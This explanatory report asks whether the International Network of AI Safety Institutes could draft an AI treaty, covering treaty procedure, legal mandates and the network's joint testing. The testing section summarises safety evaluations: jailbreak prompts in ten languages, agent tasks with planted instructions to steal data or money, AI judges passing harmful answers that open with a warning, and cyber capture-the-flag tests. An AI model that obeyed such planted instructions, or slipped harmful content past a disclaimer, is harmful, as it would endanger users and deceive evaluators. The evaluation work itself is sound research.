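# Whether the International Network of AI Safety Institutes could serve as a treaty drafting body

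## The network and the work of drafting a treaty

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is a group of government bodies that test advanced AI systems and compare their testing methods. Nine countries and the European Commission take part. Governments launched it in November 2024, and since December 2025 its official name has been the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some writers on AI policy want it to help make an international treaty on AI because its members employ people who can measure what AI models can do.

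A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. Drafting one takes several kinds of work, usually done by different people, from brokering a political bargain to specifying how to count the computing power used to develop a model. Whether the network could draft an AI treaty therefore depends on which part of this work it would do.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

The UK and the US announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Washington think tank CSIS described such institutes as publicly funded research bodies that give governments their own technical staff to examine the most advanced models. Japan, Singapore and the European Union set up theirs in early 2024.

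In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to connect these bodies. The UK Government published their text as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). Only the last paragraph of this short text concerns a network, which the leaders called a "shared ambition". Before that, they listed steps they might take together: sharing information about models, monitoring harms and incidents, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves).

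The Seoul signatories and the network's members differ slightly. Germany and Italy signed the statement but did not become members. According to CSIS, the US government announced in September 2024 that Kenya, which had not signed, would complete the initial group. The network still has the same ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

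Several members had no AI safety institute at the time. The American invitation allowed for this by inviting technical experts from each member's institute "or equivalent government-backed scientific office". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, published the invitation as *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Kenya sent its Special Envoy for Technology, Ambassador Philip Thigo, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

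The US Departments of Commerce and State co-hosted the network's launch in San Francisco in November 2024. The US AI Safety Institute, a centre inside NIST since renamed, became the network's first chair. NIST's fact sheet for the launch, *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, described the event as a "technical working meeting". The members adopted a mission statement and chose four areas of work: research, best practice in testing, common ways of interpreting test results, and the inclusion of countries outside the group. They also agreed that assessments of AI risk should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility.

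Governments and foundations also pledged more than $11 million at the launch for research on AI-generated content. Each pledged its own sum rather than contributing to a common network fund. The largest pledge was South Korea's $7.2 million over four years.

### What a member institute does

CSIS identified nine functions in the public statements of the institutes and their governments. Most institutes planned to perform the same seven: technical research, building evaluation tools, testing AI systems, publishing guidelines, sharing results with the public, convening experts, and promoting the guidelines abroad. Only the EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, also investigates breaches of the law. The other institutes can test models and advise on the results, but CSIS's survey found none responsible for enforcing rules.

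The network's members sit in different places within their states. The US centre belongs to a standards agency and the UK AI Security Institute to a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When CSIS wrote, South Korea's institute was in a government-funded research organisation and Singapore's was in a university. Japan's institute, J-AISI, reported in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) that one organisation handles both policy and technical work in the UK and in the European Commission. In Japan, the Cabinet Office and the ministries set policy and give directives, and the institute carries out the studies. J-AISI thought that such differences made coordination between countries harder. Its rough staff numbers for March 2026 were 200 at the UK institute, 60 each at the US centre and the EU AI Office, and 30 at J-AISI itself.

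Some of these people already draft technical standards as part of their jobs, though not treaties. J-AISI's standards team chaired the committees that wrote two Japanese industrial standards on AI, holding six meetings on each. Such a standard is a specification that companies can choose to follow or that a government can later write into law. Its drafters need to agree on terms and procedures, but they do not need a parliament to approve the result, and they can publish a new version when the technology changes.

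### Six meetings

J-AISI numbered the network's meetings from San Francisco to India, which makes the gathering in Seoul in July 2026 the sixth.

| Date | Place | Held beside | What the members agreed or published |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | San Francisco | No other event | Mission statement, joint statement on risk assessment |
| February 2025 | Paris | AI Action Summit | Second joint test of AI models |
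| July 2025 | Vancouver | ICML, a machine-learning conference | Third joint test, research agenda on AI-generated content |
| December 2025 | San Diego | NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | New name, UK as coordinator |
| February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | List of agreed points and open questions on evaluation |
| July 2026 | Seoul | ICML | First best-practice document |

Three of the network's six meetings took place beside scientific conferences and two beside summits of political leaders. Attendance has varied a little. Australia's industry department, DISR (2025), reports that the institute directors met on the sidelines of the conference in Vancouver, and lists every member except Kenya as represented.

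The UK became the network's coordinator at the San Diego meeting. The UK Government's press release after the meeting, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, described the role as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. The US remains an active member, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) promised that the US centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The people who attend are mostly technical staff, but they also represent their governments.

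The two documents of 2026 are the closest the network has come to drafting a common text. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points on which members agreed, including that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it and should report their methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work. Five questions stayed open. For example, members and the companies they consulted could not settle how flexible a template for test reports should be, or how much an evaluator should publish when the details might help someone misuse a model.

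By July the members had turned part of this into guidance for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's subjects, which include choosing benchmarks, making two evaluations comparable and keeping logs. The guidance also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through prompts, tools and repeated attempts. Three institutes each published their own answer to one of the open questions: Singapore on testing whole AI systems, Canada on what evaluators should disclose, and France on priorities when resources are short. The members plan to write further guidance, mainly on AI agents.

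### How states make a treaty

Treaty-making starts with a mandate, in which states authorise a person or body to negotiate an agreement and set its subject and limits. Negotiators usually work under two kinds of mandate. Governments collectively decide that talks will open, what they will cover and who will run them, often through a UN General Assembly resolution or a decision by the parties to an existing treaty. Each government also instructs its own delegation on what it may offer and what it must refuse. Foreign ministries normally lead this work, with advice from other ministries. For the European Union, the Council, made up of member states' ministers, authorises the opening of talks.

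Somebody then has to write a first draft. A government may propose a complete text, or the chair of the talks may write one after hearing the delegations. A secretariat, the permanent staff who serve a negotiation, may combine the governments' written proposals into a single document. Governments can also ask a group of experts for a draft. The choice of drafter matters because later debate tends to follow the draft's structure, and a delegation that wants something different has to persuade the others to change it.

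Most of the negotiation happens outside the formal sessions. Training slides by LRI (2025), an organisation that gives legal help to developing countries in the UN climate talks, describe the usual arrangement there. The plenary, where every delegation sits, hears general statements and takes the decisions. Contact groups work on single agenda items. Delegates hold informal consultations where the outcome is less certain, and when those stall they meet in even smaller groups called "informal informals". Governments can suggest a compromise in a non-paper, an unofficial document. Drafters put square brackets around disputed wording.

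The chair may also set up a small drafting group to write language that everyone can accept. Observers generally cannot attend it, according to *Drafting group*, an entry in InforMEA, the UN's portal on environmental treaties. An expert body with observer status could therefore advise delegations but be excluded when they settle the wording.

Treaty negotiators have to settle all bracketed text before they can finish, whereas the network's members could list the design of report templates as an open question and publish the rest. Negotiators sometimes leave a subject out or postpone it to a later meeting of the parties, but they need the other delegations to agree to the postponement.

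How well the chair and the secretariat manage the negotiations can affect the result. The 2009 climate conference in Copenhagen ended without the comprehensive agreement that governments had sought, partly because the Danish hosts and the UN climate secretariat managed it poorly. The organisers ran the talks very differently in Cancún a year later, and governments reached an agreement.

Lawyers work on the text throughout. They check that each word means the same thing in every article and language version, and they write the final clauses, which cover matters such as signature, entry into force and withdrawal. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) warns that unclear final clauses cause trouble for the parties and for the depositary, the office that keeps the treaty and records what each state does about it. UN departments must send draft final clauses to the UN's treaty lawyers before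 finalising a text for which the Secretary-General will be the depositary.

The next step is adoption, which the United Nations' *Glossary of terms relating to Treaty Actions* defines as the formal act that settles the form and content of the proposed text. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two thirds of the states present and voting at an international conference can adopt a text, unless they choose a different rule. Outside such a conference, all the states that helped draw up the text must consent. Many negotiations work by consensus anyway, so a few determined governments can hold up the text.

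A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can then sign for a country, as can anyone with formal written authority from one of them. A state that signs a multilateral treaty signals that it intends to join. Signing does not usually make it a party, according to the UN handbook, but in the meantime the state must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

A state usually consents to be bound by a treaty by ratifying it. Its government first obtains whatever approval its constitution requires, often from a parliament, and passes any laws it needs to carry out the treaty. It then deposits a signed instrument of ratification with the treaty's depositary. Parliamentary approval has no international effect until the government makes that deposit. There is generally no deadline, so years can pass between signature and ratification. A state that never signed can often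 join later by accession, which takes a single step and has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty enters into force when the conditions in its text are met, commonly a set number of ratifications.

Where governments negotiate a treaty also affects who keeps it. The UN Secretary-General was depositary for more than 550 treaties when the handbook appeared. He generally accepts only texts that came out of the General Assembly, a conference convened by a UN body, or one of the UN's regional commissions. States that negotiate outside any international organisation customarily leave the treaty with the country that hosted the negotiations.

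Amending a treaty can be as laborious as making it. Unless the treaty provides for a simpler procedure, the parties have to negotiate, adopt and ratify an amendment, and it does not bind a party that declines to accept it. Two groups of states can end up bound by different versions of the same treaty.

### Annexes and thresholds

Negotiators often put technical detail in an annex, mainly because amending the treaty itself is slow. An annex is part of the treaty, but the parties can often amend it by a shorter procedure. Commonly, a meeting of the parties adopts a change, which then takes effect for every party that does not object within a fixed period, so governments do not have to return to parliament to revise a measurement. Annexes also let diplomats negotiate an obligation while specialists work out how to tell whether a country is meeting it.

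The obvious candidate for an annex to an AI treaty is a threshold, a measured level at which an obligation begins. The EU's AI Act already has one, which places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models once training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. CSIS pointed out in 2024 that legislators had set this number without spelling out what companies above it would have to do, and had left the EU AI Office to develop codes of practice on identifying and managing the risks. The European Commission can change the number without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

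A usable threshold needs a measurement method as well as a number. For computing power, the annex would need to specify, for example, whether the total includes training after a model's main training run, or the computing that another model used to generate training data. A threshold based on a test score needs even more detail. A model that fails a task at the first attempt may succeed with better tools and fifty tries, so two laboratories could place the same model on opposite sides of the threshold unless the annex also specified how to elicit the model's abilities.

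The measurements are technical, but setting the level is partly a political choice because it determines which companies, and in practice which countries, carry the burden. Governments may therefore ask experts to define the measurement but set the level themselves, or accept expert recommendations only after a vote. They can also leave the detail out of the treaty and give legal effect to a document that another body maintains, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. This can make updating even quicker, but the parties give up some control over what they have accepted.

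### Three jobs the network might do

The most ambitious role for the network would be lead negotiator. The network or its coordinator would hold the working text and broker the bargains in it. It would have to learn in private what each delegation would accept and then propose trades, such as a later starting date for one country in return for stricter inspections that another wanted. In most multilateral talks, a chair does this job, often a senior diplomat, with support from a secretariat. Technical knowledge helps a chair, but delegations also have to trust the chair to treat them fairly, and in a global negotiation most of them would come from countries outside the network.

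If the network drafted a complete treaty, governments would still do the bargaining and could rewrite or reject the text. The draft would need to cover far more than testing, including what states must do about companies on their territory, who checks compliance, what happens in a dispute, how many ratifications bring the treaty into force and how a country can leave. The drafters would need help from treaty lawyers and some assurance that governments would use the draft as their starting point.

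If the network wrote a treaty's technical annexes, negotiators would set the main obligations and the network would supply the definitions, measurements and procedures that make them workable. CSIS described a similar role for the institutes, but in existing initiatives rather than a treaty. It argued that diplomats who lack technical depth often staff international work on AI, and that the institutes could turn broad principles into instructions developers can follow. Its example was the G7 code of conduct, in which governments called for "robust" and "trustworthy" AI systems without defining either term technically.

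Specialists can start on definitions and test methods before any government has a mandate to negotiate, and somebody has to keep revising them for as long as the treaty is in force. By contrast, a lead negotiator or the author of a full draft has largely finished once states adopt the text.

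## What the legal and founding documents allow

The network's founding mission statement gives its members no authority to negotiate. In the statement, adopted at the San Francisco launch, members "aim", "intend", "plan" and "hope" to work together (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). Each of their four areas of work is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member can withhold a test result without breaking a commitment.

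The network's members are the institutes and offices themselves, and their own leaders brought them together. The members described their institutes as "technical organisations" that advance AI safety, help governments and society understand the risks, and suggest solutions. They wanted the network to be "a forum that brings together technical expertise". The statement contains nothing about treaties, negotiations, voting or binding rules.

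The mission statement also does not give the network legal personality, which is the ability to sign agreements, own property or employ staff in its own name. Under a 1986 United Nations convention, an international organisation's capacity to make treaties depends on its own rules, and the mission statement contains no rules on making treaties. *Safer together*, an article written by the think tank The Future Society shortly before the launch, recommended a secretariat to draft terms of reference, manage admissions, raise money and represent the network abroad. It also recommended that the members use the San Francisco meeting to settle the criteria for membership. The mission statement includes neither a secretariat nor membership criteria.

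The network could take on treaty work only if member governments widened their institutes' mandates, because the members promised to work "in line with our mandates", meaning the tasks each government has given its own institute. The wording does arguably leave some room for a larger role. The members called their four areas "a first step", and a draft annex is arguably one way to "suggest solutions".

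### Who can act for a state

International law hardly regulates who writes a treaty's first draft. Article 7 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) covers later acts: adopting a text, authenticating it (fixing the wording as definitive, often by signature or initials) and consenting to be bound. An official who does any of these for a state normally needs full powers, a document in which the state names the person who may act for it. The document is unnecessary if the practice of the states concerned or the circumstances show that they meant to accept the official as a representative without it.

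Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are exempt from the need for full powers, as are some other officials for limited purposes. An ambassador can adopt a treaty text with the host country, and a delegate accredited to a conference can adopt a text there, but neither can bind the state on that basis alone. The director of a member institute is not exempt, but a government could give the director full powers or accredit the director to a treaty conference, as it could any other official. If the director initialled a treaty without such authority, the act would have no legal effect under Article 8 unless the government later confirmed it.

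These rules protect the other side in a negotiation. In a commentary reprinted with the United Nations' *Reports of the Credentials Committee*, the International Law Commission (ILC), the UN's body of legal experts, called full powers the "fundamental safeguard" by which representatives check each other's authority. States once asked for them almost every time, but now often waive them for simpler agreements. The ILC considered a wider exemption for heads of permanent missions to international organisations, but dropped it after governments commented.

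The convention's definition of full powers mentions negotiating, so a state can use a full powers document to appoint a negotiator. But Article 7 does not require one for negotiating a treaty, let alone for drafting it. The network could therefore draft a treaty whenever its members' governments allowed it. A university or a campaign group could also draft one. No such draft would have legal standing until states took it up.

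The Vienna Convention itself began as such a draft. The ILC wrote the articles as a basis for a possible convention, and governments changed them at a conference. They kept the basic rule on full powers, reworded the exception for waiving them, and removed a clause on treaty-making by the units of federal states, which the ILC had kept after an internal disagreement. The International Trade Centre's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* describes the result as a codification of customary law, which binds states whether or not they join the convention. This matters for the network because the US has signed the convention but never ratified it.

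A network draft can also acquire some legal weight after the treaty is finished. Under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter who finds a clause ambiguous may consult the treaty's preparatory work, which could include a network draft the negotiators used. Under Article 31, a term takes a special meaning if the parties intended one, so a network definition of, say, capability elicitation would gain legal force this way only if the parties chose to adopt it.

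### Washington, Brussels and London

The tighter limits come from the members' own governments. In the United States, the State Department's Circular 175 procedure requires written authority from the Secretary of State or a delegated officer before anyone negotiates a treaty or other significant agreement (U.S. Department of State, *Negotiation and Conclusion*, 2006). The same requirement covers "exploratory discussions" with another government or an international organisation.

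An official who wants this authority submits a memorandum, with a draft text if one exists, and State Department lawyers and other interested departments must clear it. Authority to negotiate does not include approval of the text or permission to sign. During the talks, negotiators may not present a position as American if it exceeds their instructions. Belonging to an organisation that exists mainly to negotiate agreements does not remove the need for clearance, since each agreement may require its own. Rewriting the network's mission statement would therefore not be enough to let the US centre negotiate a particular treaty.

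The US centre must also follow the rules of its parent department, the U.S. Department of Commerce. The department's order *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (1992) bars employees from initiating or negotiating an international agreement without a senior official's approval, and requires the department's General Counsel to be involved beforehand. The order exempts discussions that are not negotiations, and defines negotiations as "structured discussions intended to lead to an international agreement".

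Whether staff need clearance therefore depends more on the purpose of a discussion than on its technical content. Scientists at the US centre can agree with British colleagues on how to count training compute in a test report, but they would probably need clearance to write the same definition for a treaty annex. The General Counsel advises in doubtful cases. The Commerce order does not apply to negotiations that another agency leads, so the centre's staff could take part more easily as technical advisers to a State Department delegation.

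The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the international agreements that the executive makes but does not submit to the Senate as treaties. Congress extended the act in 2022 to non-binding documents that could significantly affect foreign policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). The State Department has since reported a multilateral understanding on the military use of AI under the new rule.

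The regulations that implement the act, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), also forbid any agency to conclude an international agreement without consulting the Secretary of State. The State Department tries to complete most consultations within 30 days. Most non-binding documents that international forums produce in their regular work do not have to go to Congress if they become public within 30 days. The network's best-practice papers probably fall into this category.

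The same regulations do not normally treat documents that "provide technical content for an umbrella agreement" as separate international agreements under the act. If the US had already joined an AI treaty that described its testing annexes in detail, the US might accept a text from the network as an annex without treating it as a new agreement. A vague treaty would help less, because a later document that added precise duties could count as a separate agreement.

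In the European Union, the Council controls each stage of making a treaty under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (consolidated version, European Union 2020). The European Commission normally recommends opening talks. The Council then authorises them, usually by a weighted majority of member states. It can give the negotiator instructions, called negotiating directives, and appoint a special committee that the negotiator must consult. It later decides separately on signing and concluding the agreement. Many agreements also need the European Parliament's consent.

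The EU AI Office is closer to treaty-making than most member institutes because it belongs to the Commission, which often negotiates for the EU, but the Office cannot open talks by itself. When the Council concludes a treaty, it can let the negotiator approve later changes to annexes that the treaty allows by a simplified procedure. Otherwise, the Council decides the EU's position when a treaty body adopts a measure with legal effects. A revised testing method could therefore go back to the Council's ministers even if every specialist in the network agreed on it.

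British ministers have more freedom. A Foreign Office minister told a House of Commons committee that they negotiate under the royal prerogative, a set of powers that passed from the Crown to the government. They do not need a parliamentary vote to open talks. Another department can lead a negotiation, though the Foreign Secretary is still responsible for concluding the treaty, according to *UK Treaties*, guidance from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. The UK institute's parent ministry could therefore run talks on AI.

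Foreign Office lawyers must have a chance to comment on every draft. They advise on both form and substance, except for technical matters on which another department is the expert. This division suits a technical annex well, because the UK institute's staff could write the testing procedures and the Foreign Office could handle the articles that make them binding.

### What the memoranda bind

Member institutes already cooperate under written agreements, mainly memoranda of understanding between pairs of governments. Even these can involve ministers. The British technology secretary and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed the memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024 "on behalf of the UK and the US", according to the British minister's statement in the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The institutes carry out the work but did not sign the memorandum.

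The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) presents the U.S.-UK memorandum as a more detailed basis for goals that the two governments had announced the previous November. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the institutes would jointly develop tests for the most advanced models, share information and exchange staff. The British minister introduced the list of joint activities with "we intend", using a verb of intention like those the network's members later used in their mission statement.

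In British practice, a memorandum of understanding is not legally binding. The Inner Temple Library, which serves London barristers, describes it as an informal record of an arrangement on matters that states consider unsuitable for a treaty. Australia's foreign ministry calls such documents political commitments that create no legal rights or obligations of their own. A government could stop cooperating under one without breaking international law, although this might harm its diplomatic relations. A memorandum places no duties on AI companies or on countries that have not signed it.

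Australia's rules show why institutes and their parent departments can make these arrangements fairly easily. An Australian agency drafts and negotiates its own non-binding arrangements with foreign governments, in consultation with DFAT and outside the country's treaty-making process. This is useful experience for treaty drafting because officials learn to agree on terms and divide up work, though they do not have to settle what happens when a country fails to keep its commitments.

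Under US federal regulations, whether a document is an international agreement depends on its substance rather than its title, so a "memorandum of understanding" can be one. An agency can make such an agreement in its own name. The parties must be states, state agencies or intergovernmental organisations, and they must intend to be legally bound. The undertaking must also be significant and specific. Continuing scientific cooperation, including the exchange of information, can be significant enough.

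Under these tests, the network's members are mostly state bodies of the kind that could make an agreement, and their cooperation is probably substantial enough to count. The mission statement falls short because the members expressed no intention to be bound and set out no specific duties. They could word a future document differently, but American officials would then need the State Department's consent before concluding it.

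### From a network text to a treaty text

If the network wrote a treaty or an annex, the text would need several permissions before it could bind anyone. The usual order would be:

1. The members' governments allow their institutes to work on a treaty text. The US centre would need written authority if this amounted to negotiation or exploratory talks.
2. A group of governments opens negotiations.
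3. Each government authorises and instructs its own delegation.
4. The negotiators accept the network's text as a basis for the treaty or as a proposed annex.
5. Representatives with full powers or conference accreditation adopt the final wording.
6. Governments authorise signature. In the US and the EU this is separate from permission to negotiate.
7. States consent to be bound. In the US, a treaty that goes to the Senate needs the support of two thirds of the senators present.

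The network's influence depends most on the fourth step, because delegates who prefer another draft can ignore the network's text. Writing only an annex would at first require all the same permissions, if the annex were adopted together with the treaty.

Governments could also open negotiations first and then ask the network for a draft. The institutes would then know what the treaty covered and who was likely to read their text. Drafting before negotiations open would save time, but the institutes might spend months on definitions and then see governments base the treaty on something else.

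### Could governments supply a mandate in a day?

Those who favour a larger role for the network might call the missing mandate a formality, because the governments that created it could ask it for a treaty draft. The law largely supports this view. Article 7 sets no waiting period, a US Secretary of State could authorise talks on the day a request arrived, and British ministers need no vote in Parliament.

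The EU's experience with an earlier AI treaty suggests it would take longer. In 2022 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, began work on a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The European Commission asked for a mandate to negotiate on 18 August, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2022). National officials discussed the request twice in September, sent written comments and reviewed compromise versions in late October. The Council of the European Union adopted the decision on 21 November, 95 days after the request.

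In September 2022 the Commission told the committee drafting the convention that it needed more time to align the text with the EU's AI Act. Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022) explains that EU member states could not negotiate individually in the meantime. The committee moved its November meeting to January 2023, so other countries had to wait. Civil society groups, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy, objected to the delay.

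Three months is a short delay for a treaty, and the Commission did get its mandate. Determined governments might move faster in an emergency. The delay alone is therefore a weak argument against using the network. The contents of a mandate are a better reason to take the delay seriously.

*Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022) shows how much a mandate can contain. The Council of the European Union attached negotiating directives, limited the Commission to matters within the EU's exclusive powers, and required it to consult and report regularly to a committee of national officials. Member states kept responsibility for national security. A treaty on the most dangerous AI capabilities would probably touch on national security, so the EU AI Office could not speak for the member states on every part of it. France is the only member state that belongs to the network in its own right.

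EU institutions have gone to court over such instructions, which suggests that they are more than a formality. When the Council authorised talks with Australia on linking their carbon markets, the Commission challenged the decision, including the directives and the role of the special committee. Wathelet (2015) advised the EU's Court of Justice on the case in *Opinion of Advocate General Wathelet*.

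A negotiator also needs authority to make concessions. Suppose one country wants a treaty's duties to apply from a lower threshold of training compute, and another will accept this only if its companies get two more years to comply. Specialists from the institutes could estimate which models each threshold would cover, but the extra two years would be for ministers to grant, because they answer for the effects on industry and security. For the US centre, the White House would have the final say. A government could give an institute's director this authority, but it would have to tell the director which terms to protect and which to concede, and update those instructions as the talks progressed.

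The network also has no political body above it to issue a joint mandate. For the Council of Europe's AI convention, the mandate came from the Committee of Ministers, which represents the organisation's member governments. The ministers set up a drafting committee in 2021 and in June 2022 told it to prepare a binding instrument focused on general principles and open to countries outside the organisation. The drafting committee's chair then proposed a first draft. The network's ten members would need a comparable decision from their governments, and a global negotiation would need one from many more governments.

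The Commission's original mandate did not allow the EU to join the convention, even after the talks. In 2025, the Council was preparing a separate decision for that (Council of the European Union, *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union*, 2025). The decision required the European Parliament's consent.

A mandate limited to measurement would be easier to write because governments themselves would choose the threshold. Negotiators of earlier treaties have given expert groups similarly limited tasks. The institutes would still need their governments' permission, but not the authority to trade one country's interests against another's.

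## What the joint testing exercises show

A treaty's measurement rules would be of little use if two competent laboratories could test the same AI model and reach different verdicts. The member institutes studied this problem in three joint exercises between October 2024 and July 2025, in which several institutes tested the same models and compared methods and results. Singapore and South Korea published a smaller joint exercise in 2026, and that July the whole network issued written guidance on one kind of testing.

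### Three institutes and one model

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the pilot in the weeks before the network's launch. They tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download, on three public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU covers fourteen languages, and only the US centre ran it. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the teams knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to separate good models from one another. They wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about Llama.

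| Institute | GSM8K (% correct) | SQuAD2.0 (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was more than six points lower. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently, and they allowed the model different amounts of text to reason in. After the teams fixed these differences, Singapore's score almost matched the American one, but the British and American ranges still did not overlap.

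The gap in SQuAD2.0 scores came from a deliberate difference in prompting. The US centre had Llama reason before answering and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, while the other two institutes gave it basic ones. The US centre's F1 score, which combines how much of the right answer the model gave with how little it added, was more than nine points above the British score. Both scores are valid, because they measure what the model can do with different amounts of help. But if a treaty had set a threshold of 80 on this benchmark, Llama would have exceeded it in the US test and fallen below it in the other two.

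The debugging worked because the teams met every week and could read each other's code. A treaty would have to give laboratories a right to that access, including in a dispute. In the same period, the US and UK institutes also tested an unreleased, upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) reported that they ran "separate but complementary tests", so the results give little indication of whether both institutes would have got the same score on the same test.

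### Ten languages

The second exercise tested whether a model's safeguards (its trained refusals to help with harmful requests) still work in languages other than English. Nine of the network's ten members took part, and the US was not listed among the participants. Singapore, Japan and the UK led the work, which the network presented in Paris in February 2025 as *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

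*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results. The institutes tested two downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. For some languages, the institutes used only part of the set. They newly translated more than 6,000 prompts in all.

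A third AI model judged each answer acceptable or unacceptable. Human annotators then checked its verdicts and could overrule them. By the annotators' count, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Vij and colleagues did not say which model got which score. Every language came within about 10 to 15 points of English. Jailbreaking was the weakest area.

The findings on scoring are more useful to a treaty drafter. The AI judge and the humans disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, with the largest gaps in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In one set of 400 prompts for which Japan's institute broke down its figures, human annotators found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the AI judge passed 40 of them. It also passed 19 of the second model's 30 unacceptable answers. It never rejected an answer in this set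 that the annotators had found acceptable. Across the languages, the usual problem was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. If a treaty relied on this kind of automatic scoring, models would look safer than they are, by amounts that differed between languages.

Human annotators sometimes disagreed. One model gave similar answers in English and French to a question about disabling copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. Canada's institute translated prompts for readers in Hong Kong but judged the answers by the law and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. As a result, some prompts about misuse no longer worked as tests. Negotiators would have to decide whose law defines a harmful answer before anyone could score one. This would probably be easier for the capabilities that worry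 governments most, such as help with biological weapons, than for copyright.

Singapore ran the models in all ten languages, and most other institutes translated prompts and scored answers. Japan and Australia each repeated the test in one language, with slightly different computing set-ups. The main results come from a single run per language, although the organisers had found three runs in English and two in Japanese consistent enough. The exercise is therefore better evidence of how far scorers agree than of how far laboratories do.

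### AI agents

In July 2025 the same nine members published a third exercise, on AI agents, which are models that can use software tools and carry out a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the largest the network had run. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the other, on cyberattack skills.

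For the first part, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking functions. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others made an innocent request, but a file or web page contained a planted instruction to steal data or money. A third group was innocent but easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged the results alongside human annotators. This time the organisers kept the AI verdicts separate from the annotators' main worksheet, after feedback from the previous round that seeing them could influence annotators.

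The larger agent passed 46% of its tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The AI judges did worse than in the earlier exercise, although the two are not strictly comparable. One judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. In one task an agent had to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as benign.

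An agent could have a low pass rate without being dangerous, because it also failed innocent tasks if it could not operate the tools. This happened in about 30% of the English cases. Incompetence could also raise a score. Canadian analysts found that agents resisted planted instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at carrying the instructions out. The analysts expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved. Under a treaty threshold based on such a score, a more capable model could fail a test that a less capable one had passed only because it could not carry out the planted instructions.

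The report also gives two different English pass rates for the larger agent, 57.1% in the Farsi chapter and 60% in the French one. The analysts may have treated unscorable tasks differently.

The cyber part came closer to a test of repeatability. The EU AI Office was one of three members that ran it, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025); the others were the UK institute and Australia. They used two downloadable models, called E and F in the report, and two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into or decodes something to find a hidden string of text. The sets were Intercode, with 79 puzzles, and Cybench, with 40 harder ones. All three members first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts at each puzzle, to make sure their set-ups matched, and then each changed different settings.

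With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of its attempts on Intercode but only 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. The choice of benchmark mattered far more than anything else the institutes varied. Doubling the amount of text a model could process made almost no difference, nor did changing the instructions. These results are reassuring for anyone who wants to write a standard procedure, although Seah and colleagues warned that more capable models might respond differently.

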